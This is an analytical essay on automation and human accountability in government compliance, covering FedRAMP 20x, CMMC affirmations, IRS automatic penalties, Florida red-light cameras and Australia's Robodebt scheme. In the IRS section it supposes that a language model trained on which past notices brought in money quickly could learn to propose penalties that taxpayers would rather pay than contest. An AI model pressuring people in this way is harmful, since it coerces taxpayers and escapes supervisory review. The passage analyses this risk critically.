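FedRAMP tested the 20x approach in two pilots. The first, from April to September 2025, covered services at the Low level. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports 26 complete submissions, of which the program managed to review only 13 during the pilot. Their quality ranged from excellent to "terribly confusing". FedRAMP concluded that automated checks could show a service's security in near real time and replace yearly manual assessments.

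The second pilot, for the Moderate level, ran from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions. According to FedRAMP (2026), the first services received approval on 6 March, and six more providers had it by 27 April. Reviews went much faster when providers clearly defined what would count as a failed check and when assessors had read the code behind the checks. But assessors were unsure how deep their testing should go, which is a serious weakness because the system relies on them to judge whether a passing check means anything.

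The first full certification went to a Class A service on 25 August. On 2 November, FedRAMP announced the first full Class C certification, for a search and research product from the AI company Perplexity, according to MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*. Agencies were already using the product under a limited pilot certification. FedScoop counted seven Class A certifications by then and nearly 100 products in the process, but no full Class B or D certifications.

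These results come from the program's own accounts. They show that providers can produce this kind of evidence and that FedRAMP can review it, but not whether authorising officials make better decisions with it. A fair test would give some officials the old documents and others the new data for the same services, and would include services with faults that should lead a careful official to refuse authorisation.

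### The presumption of adequacy

The FedRAMP Authorization Act requires agencies to presume that the assessment in a certified service's package is adequate for their own authorizations at the same impact level or below. The presumption lasts only while the provider meets the continuing requirements. Without the presumption, every agency might repeat the same tests and send the provider its own questionnaire. FedRAMP has never had the money or staff to review every service for the whole government, so it depends on agencies sharing their work.

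An agency can overcome the presumption by showing a "demonstrable need" for more security, such as a specific legal requirement, or by finding the package wholly or substantially deficient. Under the agency rules, it may demand extra material from a certified provider only if the head of the agency or an authorised delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. Anyone at the agency may still ask for clarification.

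The presumption applies to the assessment and does not require the official to agree that the risk is acceptable. The 2024 memorandum keeps agency heads responsible for their own security needs. The official at the benefits agency can accept every finding in the package and still refuse to store payment files in a service that takes two days to recover. The Department of Veterans Affairs also keeps these decisions separate. Under VA's *FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification Memo* (2026), a service must meet the department's own authorization requirements before it goes into operation, whether or not it had FedRAMP certification when the department bought it.

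In practice, though, the presumption makes it easier to approve a service. An official who is satisfied signs the letter, and the agency sends FedRAMP a copy. An official with a vague doubt about the evidence may need to persuade the head of the agency to make a formal finding before the provider has to supply anything more. Officials can still refuse to sign, but that is a drastic response to a vague doubt, especially when colleagues want the service and other agencies already use it. FedRAMP wants agencies to complete authorizations within days or weeks, which leaves little time to persuade the head of the agency.

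This is a reasonable division of work if the official uses the time saved to think about the agency's own risk. FedRAMP and the assessor are better placed to judge whether a test was sound, and the agency would rarely learn much by repeating it. But the official may wrongly treat the presumption as also settling whether the agency should accept the remaining risk.

### Better judgement or acceptance by default

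Frequent machine checks can give the official better information. A fault that appears at a random moment will go unnoticed for six months on average if only a yearly assessment would reveal it, but for a day and a half if there is a check every three days. The official can also see whether a provider keeps making the same mistake, which a single yearly report might not show.

The information is less useful for the part of the decision that belongs to the official. A program can establish that a connection is open, but someone at the agency has to judge how much it would matter if strangers read the files behind it. Better checks would not remove the need for that judgment, though better software might help the official make it, for example by matching each reported flaw to the data the agency stores in the affected service.

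An agency that used 60 cloud services would receive at least 720 monthly reports a year. Nobody could give each one much thought, so FedRAMP's advice to filter them is sensible. But the filter relies on the provider's ratings, and a long run of passing checks may encourage automation bias. FedRAMP found in its second pilot that showing validation results over time increased users' confidence in a provider's security. That confidence is useful only if the checks cover the risks that matter to the agency.

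FedRAMP also tests providers more strictly than it tests agencies. Every quarter, it checks whether certified providers respond to its messages. In July 2026, 10 of 662 services failed to respond, and FedRAMP began the process of revoking their certifications. The agency rules contain no comparable test of whether anyone has read a provider's reports. It is therefore easiest for an official to let an authorization continue, and the authorization looks the same whether or not the official has considered the latest evidence.

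An agency can change this through the terms of its own authorizations. The benefits agency could rate flaws by their effect on its payment files, regardless of the provider's rating, and require staff to bring the serious ones to the authorizing official by name. It could also make the authorization lapse if a serious flaw remained open after a set time, unless the official renewed it in writing.

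FedRAMP's rules already include a similar limit for Class A services, which agencies should not authorise for more than 12 months unless the provider is seeking a higher class. A lapse could cut staff off from files they need that day, so the official would need a warning well in advance. If every minor flaw required a renewal, officials would soon sign without reading, so the agency should reserve the requirement for flaws that could stop its payments or expose the people it serves.

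## Affirming: the signature of the regulated organisation

A defence contractor's status under CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification program, lapses unless a senior person at the company signs again every year. That signature is the company's *affirmation*. An agency's authorization for a cloud service, by contrast, can continue without further action by the official who signed it.

The Department of Defense announced CMMC in 2019 partly to move away from "self-attestation" (Department of Defense, 2024). The program still requires an affirmation at every level, even where outsiders do the assessment.

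An assessor sees the company's systems briefly, and the resulting certificate can last three years. During that time the company may buy a server or lose the engineer who looked after the firewall, and somebody at the company will know about these changes when the assessor does not. The affirmation also includes a promise about the future. Keeping that promise takes money and staff, which a senior person at the company can commit and neither an assessor nor a piece of software can.

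The department relies heavily on the annual affirmation. When it wrote CMMC into its contracts in 2025, it dropped a requirement to report lapses in security or changes in compliance to the contracting officer. According to Mondaq, the department considered incident reports and the annual affirmation sufficient.

### The affirming official

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) defines the *affirming official* as the company's senior representative who is responsible for ensuring that it complies with CMMC and has the authority to affirm that it continues to comply. The definition does not mention technical knowledge.

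The official must affirm when the company reaches conditional or final status, every year after final status, and after any assessment that closes a plan of action. At Level 2, a company can get conditional status with a score of at least 80 per cent if it lists its remaining gaps in a plan of action, but the plan may not include the most serious gaps. The company then has 180 days to close the gaps. Subcontractors need their own affirming officials.

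The official gives a name, title and contact details, and attests that the company "has implemented and will maintain implementation of all applicable CMMC security requirements" for its status. The statement covers every information system within the scope of the assessment. A requirement still counts as met despite a temporary deficiency if the company has a suitable plan to fix it and is making progress. A single fault shown on a monitoring screen therefore does not make the affirmation false, but it may if nobody is working to fix it.

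The *Affirming Official (AO) for CMMC Tutorial* from the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS), the department's supplier database, explains how to sign an affirmation there. The official opens the assessment, reads a pop-up window, ticks a box to certify the statement and clicks "Affirm". For a Level 2 or 3 assessment, the official can choose to expand more detail. The button for the annual renewal appears 60 days before the old affirmation expires. The tutorial includes no step in which the official says how anyone checked the company's compliance.

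Under the department's contract clause, DFARS's *Contractor Compliance With the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Level Requirements* (2025), a final status is "current" only if the affirmation is no more than a year old and compliance has not changed since the status date. According to Holland & Knight's *CMMC Affirmation Trap*, a company without a current affirmation cannot win a contract that requires CMMC, and the government cannot exercise an option to extend one.

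The department's suspension of outside assessments in July 2026 made the signature more important. Companies must still assess themselves and affirm the result, and Mondaq's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) describes their legal exposure as "if anything, sharper".

### What the signer has to know

A false affirmation can lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets the US government recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each false claim. A private person can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money.

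The Act applies only to someone who acts "knowingly". It defines this as any of three states of mind, which the US Supreme Court explained in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023). *Actual knowledge* is awareness that a statement is false. *Deliberate ignorance* is being aware of a substantial risk that it is false and choosing not to find out. *Reckless disregard* is making the statement while conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it is false. The government does not have to prove an intent to defraud, but an honest mistake is not enough for liability.

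The falsehood must also matter to the government's decision to pay. National Law Review's *A Growing Trend* (2026) notes that courts have not yet made clear when a cybersecurity failure is central enough to a contract to meet this test.

Suppose a company that makes aircraft parts buys a compliance dashboard, which collects settings from the company's computers and shows each of the 110 Level 2 requirements in green or red. Everything is green, but nobody connected the dashboard to an old workshop server where any employee can open sensitive military drawings, so the statement the affirming official signs is false.

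If she had staff check a sample of the dashboard's results, she probably did not act knowingly. Suppose they picked 11 requirements at random, tested them directly on the machines, and found and fixed one error. Any particular requirement had only a one in ten chance of being in the sample, and the sample could not have revealed the server if staff chose the machines from the dashboard's own list. But someone who tests a tool and corrects the errors she finds is not ignoring the risk. The sample would count against her if it had turned up four errors in 11 and she had signed without looking further.

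If she never opened the dashboard, her liability depends on why. If she had heard that it missed machines and avoided it for that reason, she was deliberately ignorant. If she was merely busy, the government would argue reckless disregard, since she vouched for every system knowing that she had looked at nothing. Her best defence would be that a competent security manager had reviewed the results and reported to her, because the CMMC rule does not require her to check personally, but that defence fails if nobody had looked. The Supreme Court left open in *SuperValu* whether the Act also covers someone who never thought about an obvious risk.

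Her position is worst if staff contradicted the dashboard. Suppose the security manager emailed her about the server a week before she signed. If she believed him, she had actual knowledge. If she told him not to investigate, she was deliberately ignorant. If she left the question open because the affirmation was due, she probably showed reckless disregard. She could still have signed honestly if she had sent someone to examine the server and had good reason to conclude that the manager was wrong. The green dashboard would not help her, because it did not cover the server he had warned her about.

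### Settlements so far

The largest cybersecurity settlement under the Act also involved alleged warnings from staff. In November 2026 the aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million. Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026) reports the government's allegation that consultants had found dozens of missing safeguards in 2018 and again in 2024. ILC's former security director brought the case, saying the company had not acted on concerns he raised internally. He will receive $2.35 million, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026). A $5 million settlement with Johnson Controls, which allegedly lacked "sufficient information regarding its systems", followed ten days after the ILC announcement.

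Other companies reported scores far above their real ones. LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor, reported a perfect 110, but government assessors gave it -170 on a scale that starts at -203. It agreed to pay $507,144, according to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* (June 2026). In March 2025, MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million, according to the Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity*. Holland & Knight reports that MORSECORP had submitted a positive score when its true score was -142, and that it did not correct the score until three months after a subpoena. In September 2026, Honeywell Aerospace settled for $2,042,518, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act* (2026).

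None of these accounts mentions an automated dashboard or an AI tool. The closest case is Georgia Tech's, which its contracting arm settled for $875,000 in September 2025. Mondaq's *From Yellow Jackets To Red Flags* reports that the government alleged the university's score described a "fictitious" computing environment instead of the systems that held sensitive information. A dashboard connected to the wrong machines would produce the same kind of error, though perhaps without any intent to deceive.

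The settlements are a limited guide to how courts would treat the aircraft-parts company, because they mostly resolve allegations that no court has tested. The alleged failings at ILC, Johnson Controls, LOGZONE and Georgia Tech also ended before November 2025, when CMMC affirmations became a condition of contracts. It is still an open question how far an official may rely on software that she honestly believed.

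### Answering for the tool's output

FedRAMP addresses reliance on software more directly by making the provider responsible for the accuracy and completeness of everything in its certification package, "especially" when an assessor, an adviser or external tools supply the information. A provider seeking Class C on the 20x path must use automated checks, but it remains responsible if they produce a wrong answer.

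FedRAMP also forbids third parties from applying for certification on a provider's behalf. They may still help prepare the material. FedRAMP used to let assessors submit applications, but this caused confusion about who was responsible for the contents. The rule would make it hard to justify letting a compliance vendor's software assemble and submit an application by itself, even if every fact in it were correct.

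These two rules make the company responsible but, unlike CMMC, don't require a named executive to vouch for the package. But FedRAMP requires more recent evidence than CMMC. The provider must have verified and validated the package within the seven days before it applies, whereas a CMMC official renewing an affirmation may be vouching for an assessment almost three years old.

### The engineer's seal

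American engineers have a stricter rule about signing. State-licensed engineers stamp plans with a personal seal before anyone builds from them. In North Carolina, engineers may seal only work over which they had *responsible charge*, meaning they directed the work as it developed, had authority to change or reject it, and can answer questions about the engineering decisions.

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors applied this rule to AI in its July 2025 *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. Engineers must control the data that goes into the tool, keep records of inputs and outputs, and be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". They should not use AI for projects outside their existing competence.

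NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards, adopted a looser position the same year, telling engineers to check AI output independently before using it and to document the methods, data and assumptions behind it. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent this position to its licensees as guidance in January 2026, in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noting that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule.

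The difference between reproducing an AI's work and checking it will grow as AI improves. Suppose a model proposes an unusual roof truss that uses a fifth less steel. An engineer might never have thought of the design but could still calculate, with ordinary software, whether it will carry the snow. The NCEES position would let her seal it after that check. Under North Carolina's guidelines, she would have to argue that she need only reproduce the calculations, not the idea for the design. Her argument seems sensible, since people will rely on the seal as assurance that the roof is strong enough.

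A quick look at the end would not satisfy North Carolina's board or the ethics board of NSPE, the engineers' professional society. The NSPE board considered the case of an engineer who thoroughly checked an AI-written report but reviewed AI-assisted design documents only "at a high level". In North Carolina, that high-level review would fall well short of the requirement to direct the work throughout its development.

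An engineer who seals a plan without responsible charge breaks the North Carolina rule even if the building is sound, whereas an affirming official who signs without reading anything faces no False Claims Act liability if the company happens to comply. The engineers' rule would not apply in full to CMMC, because no executive could personally direct all the work behind 110 requirements. But part of it could apply if affirming officials were expected to know, before signing, which systems the dashboard covers, who tested it and what warnings remain open.

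### Someone to blame

In the settlements above, the companies paid, which counts against the objection that the signature only identifies someone to blame. ILC's whistleblower also sued a former owner, a later owner and an accredited assessment company that had worked for ILC, but he dropped those claims. The official who signs may still be too senior to understand the evidence and under pressure to sign because the company needs the contract.

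Liability gives a company a reason to pay for checking only if false statements are likely to come to light. Suppose a company would pay $2 million if the government discovered a false affirmation. A good independent check costs $50,000 and would cut the chance of making one from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. If the government discovers one false affirmation in 20, the check saves an average of $20,000, and a company that looks only at the money won't buy it. If the government discovers one in four, the check saves an average of $100,000 and is worth buying.

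Actual prices make the reply look weaker for small companies. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports a Small Business Administration estimate of $593,800 for each certification that needs an outside assessor. That is more than LOGZONE paid to settle four years of alleged failings. LOGZONE also had legal costs and damage to its reputation, but a small contractor could still decide to risk a similar settlement.

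Checking can increase a company's legal exposure, because a consultant's report of missing safeguards becomes evidence of what the company knew. The rule on deliberate ignorance exists partly to stop companies from avoiding such reports. But Law360 (2025) reported that an outside assessment could help contractors defend themselves against False Claims Act enforcement.

Some evidence suggests that companies pay for checking when the government does not require it. In the Redspin survey that MeriTalk reported, 78.2 per cent of contractors already had certification or were still working toward it after the suspension. Many may have continued because customers demanded it or they expected the requirement to return. The survey does not show that fear of liability was the reason.

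The chance of discovery depends largely on employees. Arnold & Porter counts 17 settlements since the government began its cybersecurity fraud initiative in 2021. Whistleblowers started the cases that led to 11 of them, and were typically people responsible for security or information technology. A company that replaces most of its security staff with a dashboard will have fewer people who could notice a forgotten server, warn the official or report the company. The dashboard's logs may help investigators afterwards, but only for the machines it monitors.

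With little extra work, the department could make it harder for officials to sign without reviewing the evidence by adding a few questions to the SPRS screen. The official would name the person who tested the evidence, state which systems any automated tool did not cover, and list the staff warnings that remained unresolved. Some officials would paste in the same answers every year. But an official who answered "none" to the question about warnings a week after receiving the security manager's email would find it much harder to call the false affirmation an honest mistake.

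## Enforcing: penalties, debts and the choice of whom to investigate

When a contractor signs a false affirmation or a taxpayer leaves income off a return, an agency has to decide whether to act. If it does, it usually selects the case, alleges a breach, determines whether the breach happened, imposes a sanction and collects the money. An official can make decisions at each of these five steps. In collection, for example, the official has to choose between a reminder, an instalment plan and a debt collector. When software takes over a step, the decision at that step may pass to whoever wrote the software's rules, perhaps years before the case arose.

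### Tax penalties and the supervisor's signature

In the United States, an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) employee usually can't impose a tax penalty alone. Section 6751(b) of the tax code, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Sec. 6751 Procedural requirements*, requires the employee's immediate supervisor or a designated higher official to personally approve the initial determination in writing. Congress passed the rule in 1998 to stop agents from pressuring taxpayers to settle by threatening unjustified penalties.

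The rule exempts certain routine charges, such as those for filing or paying late, and "any other penalty automatically calculated through electronic means". The US Tax Court interpreted that phrase in *Walquist v. Commissioner*, the subject of Tax Notes' *Tax Court Upholds Deficiencies, Imposes Frivolous Argument Penalty* (2019).

Craig and Maria Walquist of Minnesota reported $94,114 of income for 2014, then subtracted $87,648 as a "Remand for Lawful Money Reduction", a deduction that does not exist. They also left out $1,215 of unemployment pay, which the IRS found by matching their return against third-party reports. On 26 July 2017 a program sent the couple a letter that proposed more tax and a penalty and gave them 30 days to respond. They did not respond, and on 30 August the program issued a formal notice demanding $13,832 in tax and a $2,766 penalty that no IRS examiner had reviewed.

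This penalty is 20 per cent of the underpayment and applies when a taxpayer understates the tax due by more than $5,000 or 10 per cent, whichever is greater. Judge Albert Lauber held that the exemption applied because the program had followed a formula taken from the statute. He added that a penalty no human had reviewed could hardly serve as a bargaining chip. He also found no "individual making such determination" whose supervisor could sign, and he rejected the idea of looking for the computer's supervisor.

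In *Pintarich*, a year earlier, an Australian court had found that there was no decision to cancel the interest because no official had reached a conclusion about it. In *Walquist*, the lack of a human decision-maker made the penalty easier to impose. The American exception is much narrower than a deeming clause because it removes the need for a signature without settling whose decision the program's output is. The *Walquist* court nevertheless treated the notice as the agency's own.

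The program had also calculated the wrong amount, because it left out the income the Walquists did report. The IRS cut the tax to $12,220 and the penalty to $2,444 after the couple went to court. Their arguments in court were nonsense, and Lauber made them pay another $12,500 for persisting with them. But if they had ignored the notice, they would probably have owed the larger amount.

The IRS's final regulations, *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024), now define the exception. A penalty qualifies if an IRS program automatically generates the notice that proposes it. It stops qualifying if the taxpayer challenges the penalty or the underlying tax and an employee considers the challenge before the penalty becomes final. In one of the IRS's examples, a taxpayer only asks for more time, so the penalty still needs no supervisory approval.

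Someone who commented on the draft warned that if a taxpayer objects and no employee reads the objection, the penalty remains exempt from supervisory approval. The IRS replied that its policy is to give such evidence "full and fair consideration", and that if nobody had considered the case, there would be no employee whose supervisor could approve the penalty. That follows from the wording of the statute, but it means that nobody reviews the penalty if the taxpayer's letter is lost.

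### When a model proposes the penalty

Lauber relied on a formula, but the regulations do not mention one. According to Tax Notes' *ABA Tax Section Suggests Changes to Proposed Supervisory Approval Regs*, the American Bar Association's tax lawyers asked the IRS to adopt the factors from *Walquist* expressly. The IRS did not. A language model that read a return, inferred that the taxpayer had been careless and sent out a notice would therefore seem to meet the definition as easily as the program in *Walquist* did.

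US law also penalises negligence. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office inside the IRS, has asked Congress to remove negligence from the exception, because judging it requires analysing the taxpayer's state of mind. It recommends that an employee determine every negligence penalty and a supervisor approve it.

The Tax Court has already allowed automation to go somewhat beyond arithmetic. Camp (2023), in *Lesson From The Tax Court*, discusses its ruling on Piper Trucking & Leasing, a company that the IRS penalised for *intentional* disregard of the rules on information it had to file. As Tax Notes' *No Approval Required for Automatically Calculated Penalty* shows, the company had not answered a letter, a program then determined the penalty without human involvement, and the court held that no supervisor had to approve it. The program presumably followed a fixed rule,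 but that rule replaced a judgement about what somebody at the company had intended.

A taxpayer facing a penalty proposed by a model could argue that "calculated" means working out a sum, not inferring a state of mind. The IRS could answer that two of Lauber's reasons apply to any program, because no agent is bargaining and no supervisor exists. The taxpayer seems to have the better argument, because Lauber also relied on the charges that the statute lists beside the exception, all of which a simple formula can produce. A model might also put the same pressure on taxpayers as a bargaining agent would. If the IRS trained it on which past notices had brought in money quickly, it could learn to propose penalties that people would rather pay than contest, even if no employee meant to threaten anyone.

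The exception also gives an agency short of staff an incentive to stop having employees review the model's drafts, since that is easier than adding a supervisor's approval. If an employee reads a draft, agrees with it and proposes the penalty, a supervisor must approve it, but the same notice needs no approval if the model sends it automatically. Congress could prevent this by limiting the exception to formulas that appear in the statute.

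The supervisor's approval may be a weak check. The IRS accepts any writing that shows assent, even without a signature or particular words, and it declined to require a timestamped digital signature. If the taxpayer can contest the penalty in the Tax Court before paying, the supervisor may approve it as late as the day the IRS sends the formal notice. The Taxpayer Advocate Service wants approval to come before the IRS first proposes the penalty in writing, so that the approval does not become an "after-the-fact rubber stamp". The House of Representatives has passed a bill to require this for certain penalties, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service described the bill as pending in the Senate. *IRS Gets Penalty Approval Wrong, Justices Told* (Farrell, 2026) reports that a couple asked the Supreme Court in April 2026 to reject the agency's reading of the rule.

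Automatic penalties are hardest on people who do not respond. A post on Tax Notes argues that these penalties are in practice final for poor taxpayers. In 2026 the IRS also began to forgive certain first penalties automatically through its Automatic Exemption from Penalty program, which replaces a manual process, as Current Federal Tax Developments' *The National Taxpayer Advocate’s Perspective* (2026) explains. The National Taxpayer Advocate calls the program an automated system, not AI, and praises it because relief should not depend on a person's income or ability to reach the IRS by phone. Forgiving a penalty by mistake loses the government a little money, while imposing one by mistake may take money from someone who does not know how to object.

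### Two cities and one camera company

Software often supplies evidence for a person to act on, and two Florida cases concern how much sorting may happen before that person sees it. Florida law lets a trained traffic officer issue a ticket based on images from a red-light camera, and it "does not prohibit a review of information" by a city's agent beforehand. The cities of Hollywood and Aventura both hired a private company, American Traffic Solutions. Its human reviewers did the sorting, so the cases apply to a model only by analogy.

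In Hollywood, the red-light camera company looked at the images first and passed a case to the officer only after deciding there had been a violation, according to Midpage's *City of Hollywood v. Eric Arem* (2014). When the officer clicked "Accept", the company printed and posted the notice. CBS News' *Court Sides With Hollywood Motorist In Red-Light Camera Case* reports that in October 2014 an appeal court reversed its own April decision and upheld the dismissal of Eric Arem's ticket. The court held that Hollywood had unlawfully let the company use "unfettered discretion" to choose which images the officer saw.

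Luis Torres Jimenez got his ticket in Aventura for turning right on red where a sign forbade it. He admitted the offence but challenged the city's camera system. According to the Florida Supreme Court, the company sent about 5,000 images to the police each month and set aside about 3,000. It set some aside because the camera had misfired or the number plate was illegible, and others because they did not meet the city's written guidelines.

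The company had drafted much of the guidelines by listing the points that needed a decision and suggesting answers. For example, it offered four ways to define where an intersection begins, and Aventura chose the painted stop line. The city wrote its own answers on several points. The company had to send the police any image that was doubtful or that the guidelines did not cover. It also recorded a reason for each image it set aside, and a police sergeant looked over those reports from time to time.

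For each remaining case, an officer could see two photographs, a 12-second video and data such as the car's speed and the timing of the light. Clicking "accept" put the officer's electronic signature and badge number on the ticket. Officers approved 65 to 70 per cent of the cases they saw, so they rejected at least 1,500 a month.

The Florida Supreme Court upheld Jimenez's ticket in May 2018, holding that a city's agent may review camera images for any purpose except to decide whether there is probable cause for a ticket. WUSF (2018) described a long controversy over whether such cameras are there for safety or for money.

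The facts partly explain why Arem won and Jimenez lost. The Florida Third District Court of Appeal's *State Ex Rel. City of Aventura v. Jimenez* distinguished the Hollywood case because Aventura's close calls went to the police, who did not "merely acquiesce" in the company's view. But the courts also disagreed about the law. The Florida Second District Court of Appeal (2016) rejected the Hollywood ruling in a case from Oldsmar, and the Supreme Court then disapproved the Hollywood ruling to the extent that it conflicted with the Supreme Court's own. Hollywood might therefore win today if it could show that the company followed written guidelines.

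The Supreme Court decided only what "review" means in one statute, because Jimenez had by then dropped the broader argument about how much police work a city may hand over. The court's emphasis on written guidelines still matters for AI, because a city could give a language model Aventura's guidelines and test whether the model follows them. A model trained only on officers' past approvals would instead learn a dividing line that nobody at the city had chosen.

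### Cases that close without a decision

The 3,000 images that the police did not review each month raise a different problem, because nobody in the police decided to let those drivers go. At a hearing in Jimenez's case, Judge Thomas Logue pressed the city's lawyer about a driver who turns right at ten miles an hour. He said the company puts such a case in "the non-prosecute box", according to WFSU's *Appeals Courts Reach Different Decisions On Red Light Cameras* (2016). The city had, however, approved the rule that the company applied.

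The Florida Supreme Court saw no legal fault in this. It compared Jimenez to a speeding driver who complains that the police did not stop other speeders, and noted that he had not alleged discrimination. That is a fair answer to somebody who broke the law, but it does not help pedestrians at the crossing or a city council that wants to know whether its cameras make the street safer.

The choice of whom to investigate also tends to escape review because it does not formally settle anything. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper from Australia's Attorney-General's Department, describes a decision as something final or operative that determines the matter. An automated step that only contributes to the process is not a decision. Someone the software flags may therefore have to wait for the outcome before challenging anything. Those it passes over have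 no reason to complain, and anyone harmed as a result may never learn that the software was involved.

Suppose a food regulator oversees 1,000 plants, of which 50 have serious breaches. Its software flags 100 plants, and inspectors find breaches at 40 of them, eight times the rate they would expect from visiting plants at random. The software looks successful to the regulator, but the other ten plants in breach are among the 900 that nobody visits. If the regulator retrains the software only on its inspectors' results, the software will learn nothing about the kinds of plant it never flags.

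The regulator could inspect 90 of those 900 plants, chosen at random. It would find one of the ten on average, with about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. This would not protect the customers of the other nine, but it would let the regulator estimate what the software misses and give an official a basis for deciding whether the threshold for a visit is right.

The available data can determine who gets selected before anyone sets a threshold. The IRS found the Walquists' missing unemployment pay because the state of Minnesota had reported it. A matching program cannot find unreported cash that a customer paid a builder, so it will tend to select people with wages and benefits.

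The NSW Food Authority faces a similar choice with the AI tool it sought in early 2026 to sort penalty notices for its "Name and Shame" website. Staff have a strong reason to check the notices the tool marks as ready to publish, since a mistake could wrongly shame a business. If they don't also sample the notices it rejects, a business with a valid penalty could stay off the website because the tool misread someone's handwriting.

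### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated much more of the sequence. The Department of Human Services created it to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024). The government was already comparing tax records with the income people had reported to the welfare agency, and staff investigated the differences. From 2015 the scheme kept the comparison but removed the human investigation (Carney, *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2026). The software used fixed rules and no machine learning.

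Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax records gave annual totals. The department estimated fortnightly earnings by *income averaging*, which spread the annual total evenly over the fortnights. For example, a woman might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging her annual total of A$26,000 would have given her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If that income reduced the benefit by A$400 a fortnight, the program would have calculated a debt of A$5,200, even though she owed nothing.

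Averaging works only for people with steady incomes, and Carney notes that the government's own data contradicted the assumption that people on benefits had steady incomes. The government normally has to show that someone owes it money, but the department reversed this burden of proof and made people show that the average was wrong, through an online system and perhaps with payslips several years old. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that some people could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress.

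Some people faced a penalty on top of the debt. A penalty required compelling evidence that the person had broken the reporting rules, but internal legal advice seems to have assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the person must have failed to report a change in income. The royal commission that later investigated the scheme called this "an extraordinary assumption", in a passage reproduced by the campaign group Self-Employed Australia. One annual figure from the tax office was thus used as the reason to select someone, the proof of a debt and the proof of fault.

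The department then passed some debts to private collectors, who had incentives to mention how the government could enforce them. At its peak in 2017, the scheme produced 20,000 debt notices a week, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*. Tribunal members repeatedly struck down debts that relied on averaging, but each ruling corrected only one person's case, and the scheme continued.

The scheme ended because it had no legal basis. In November 2019, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the Federal Court declared a debt unlawful because average income was not evidence of what the person had earned in any particular fortnight. Since 2001, section 6A of the social security law had let a program make the Secretary's decisions. That could not have made the scheme lawful, because treating a program's output as the Secretary's decision does not supply the evidence the Secretary would have needed.

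Carney counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and A$1.751 billion that the government had to repay or write off. The government had wrongly collected more than A$750 million of that from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. The scheme's planners had suggested it would save A$1.5 billion, but the Greens, citing the royal commission, say it cost the government a net A$565 million. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the scheme was linked to suicides.

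### The unlawful rule and the missing officers

Robodebt's rule was unlawful, and no official checked its results. People often confuse these two faults. If officers had signed every notice but relied on income averaging alone, every debt would still have been unlawful. But a program that compared actual fortnightly earnings with actual payments could have calculated many debts correctly without an officer, provided that a statute allowed it and people could appeal.

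Removing the officers made the unlawful rule much more harmful. If each case had taken an officer one hour, 20,000 notices a week would have needed more than 500 officers, so the department could not have sent unlawful notices so quickly. An officer might also have phoned an employer, or noticed that the woman in the example had lost her job in December. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the royal commission found the system "extremely rigid" because the coded rules stayed in place until somebody changed them.

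But people with the power to change those rules were there throughout. The New Daily reports evidence that officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was lawful. Putting a junior officer back into each case would have done little to fix that, because the officer would have worked under the same instructions and might have had to apply the average or explain to a manager why the savings were falling short.

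The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, and different ones address the two faults. Recommendations 15.1 and 15.2, which concern the rule, would require every new policy proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law and to include any legal advice on that question.

Recommendation 17.1 is that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Where an agency automates decisions, people should have a clear path to review, and the department's website should explain in plain language how the process works. Independent experts should also be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. This last measure might have exposed Robodebt early, since anyone who knew how casual workers are paid could have seen the problem with dividing a year's income by 26. Recommendation 17.2 is that the government consider a body to monitor and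 audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use.

The government agreed to consider both. *No more Robodebt* (The Medical Republic, 2026) reports that Kate Chaney, the MP whose private member's bill would carry them out, says the government has implemented neither.

Carney tests the reforms made so far by imagining a scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality. A court stopped the real scheme on a point of law, after tribunals, the ombudsman and parliamentary committees had failed to stop it. If a scheme were lawful but its calculations were wrong, people could still appeal individually, and Carney thinks that process now works adequately. He is much less confident that anyone would have to correct the program for everyone who did not appeal.

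## When human involvement counts as a decision

An officer who had to apply Robodebt's average would have been a decision-maker in name only. A similar problem arises under European data protection law, which gives people extra rights against important decisions made without human involvement. An organisation can try to avoid its duties by having somebody click "approve" at the end, so courts and regulators have had to work out what a person must do before a decision counts as human.

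### A score that was already a decision

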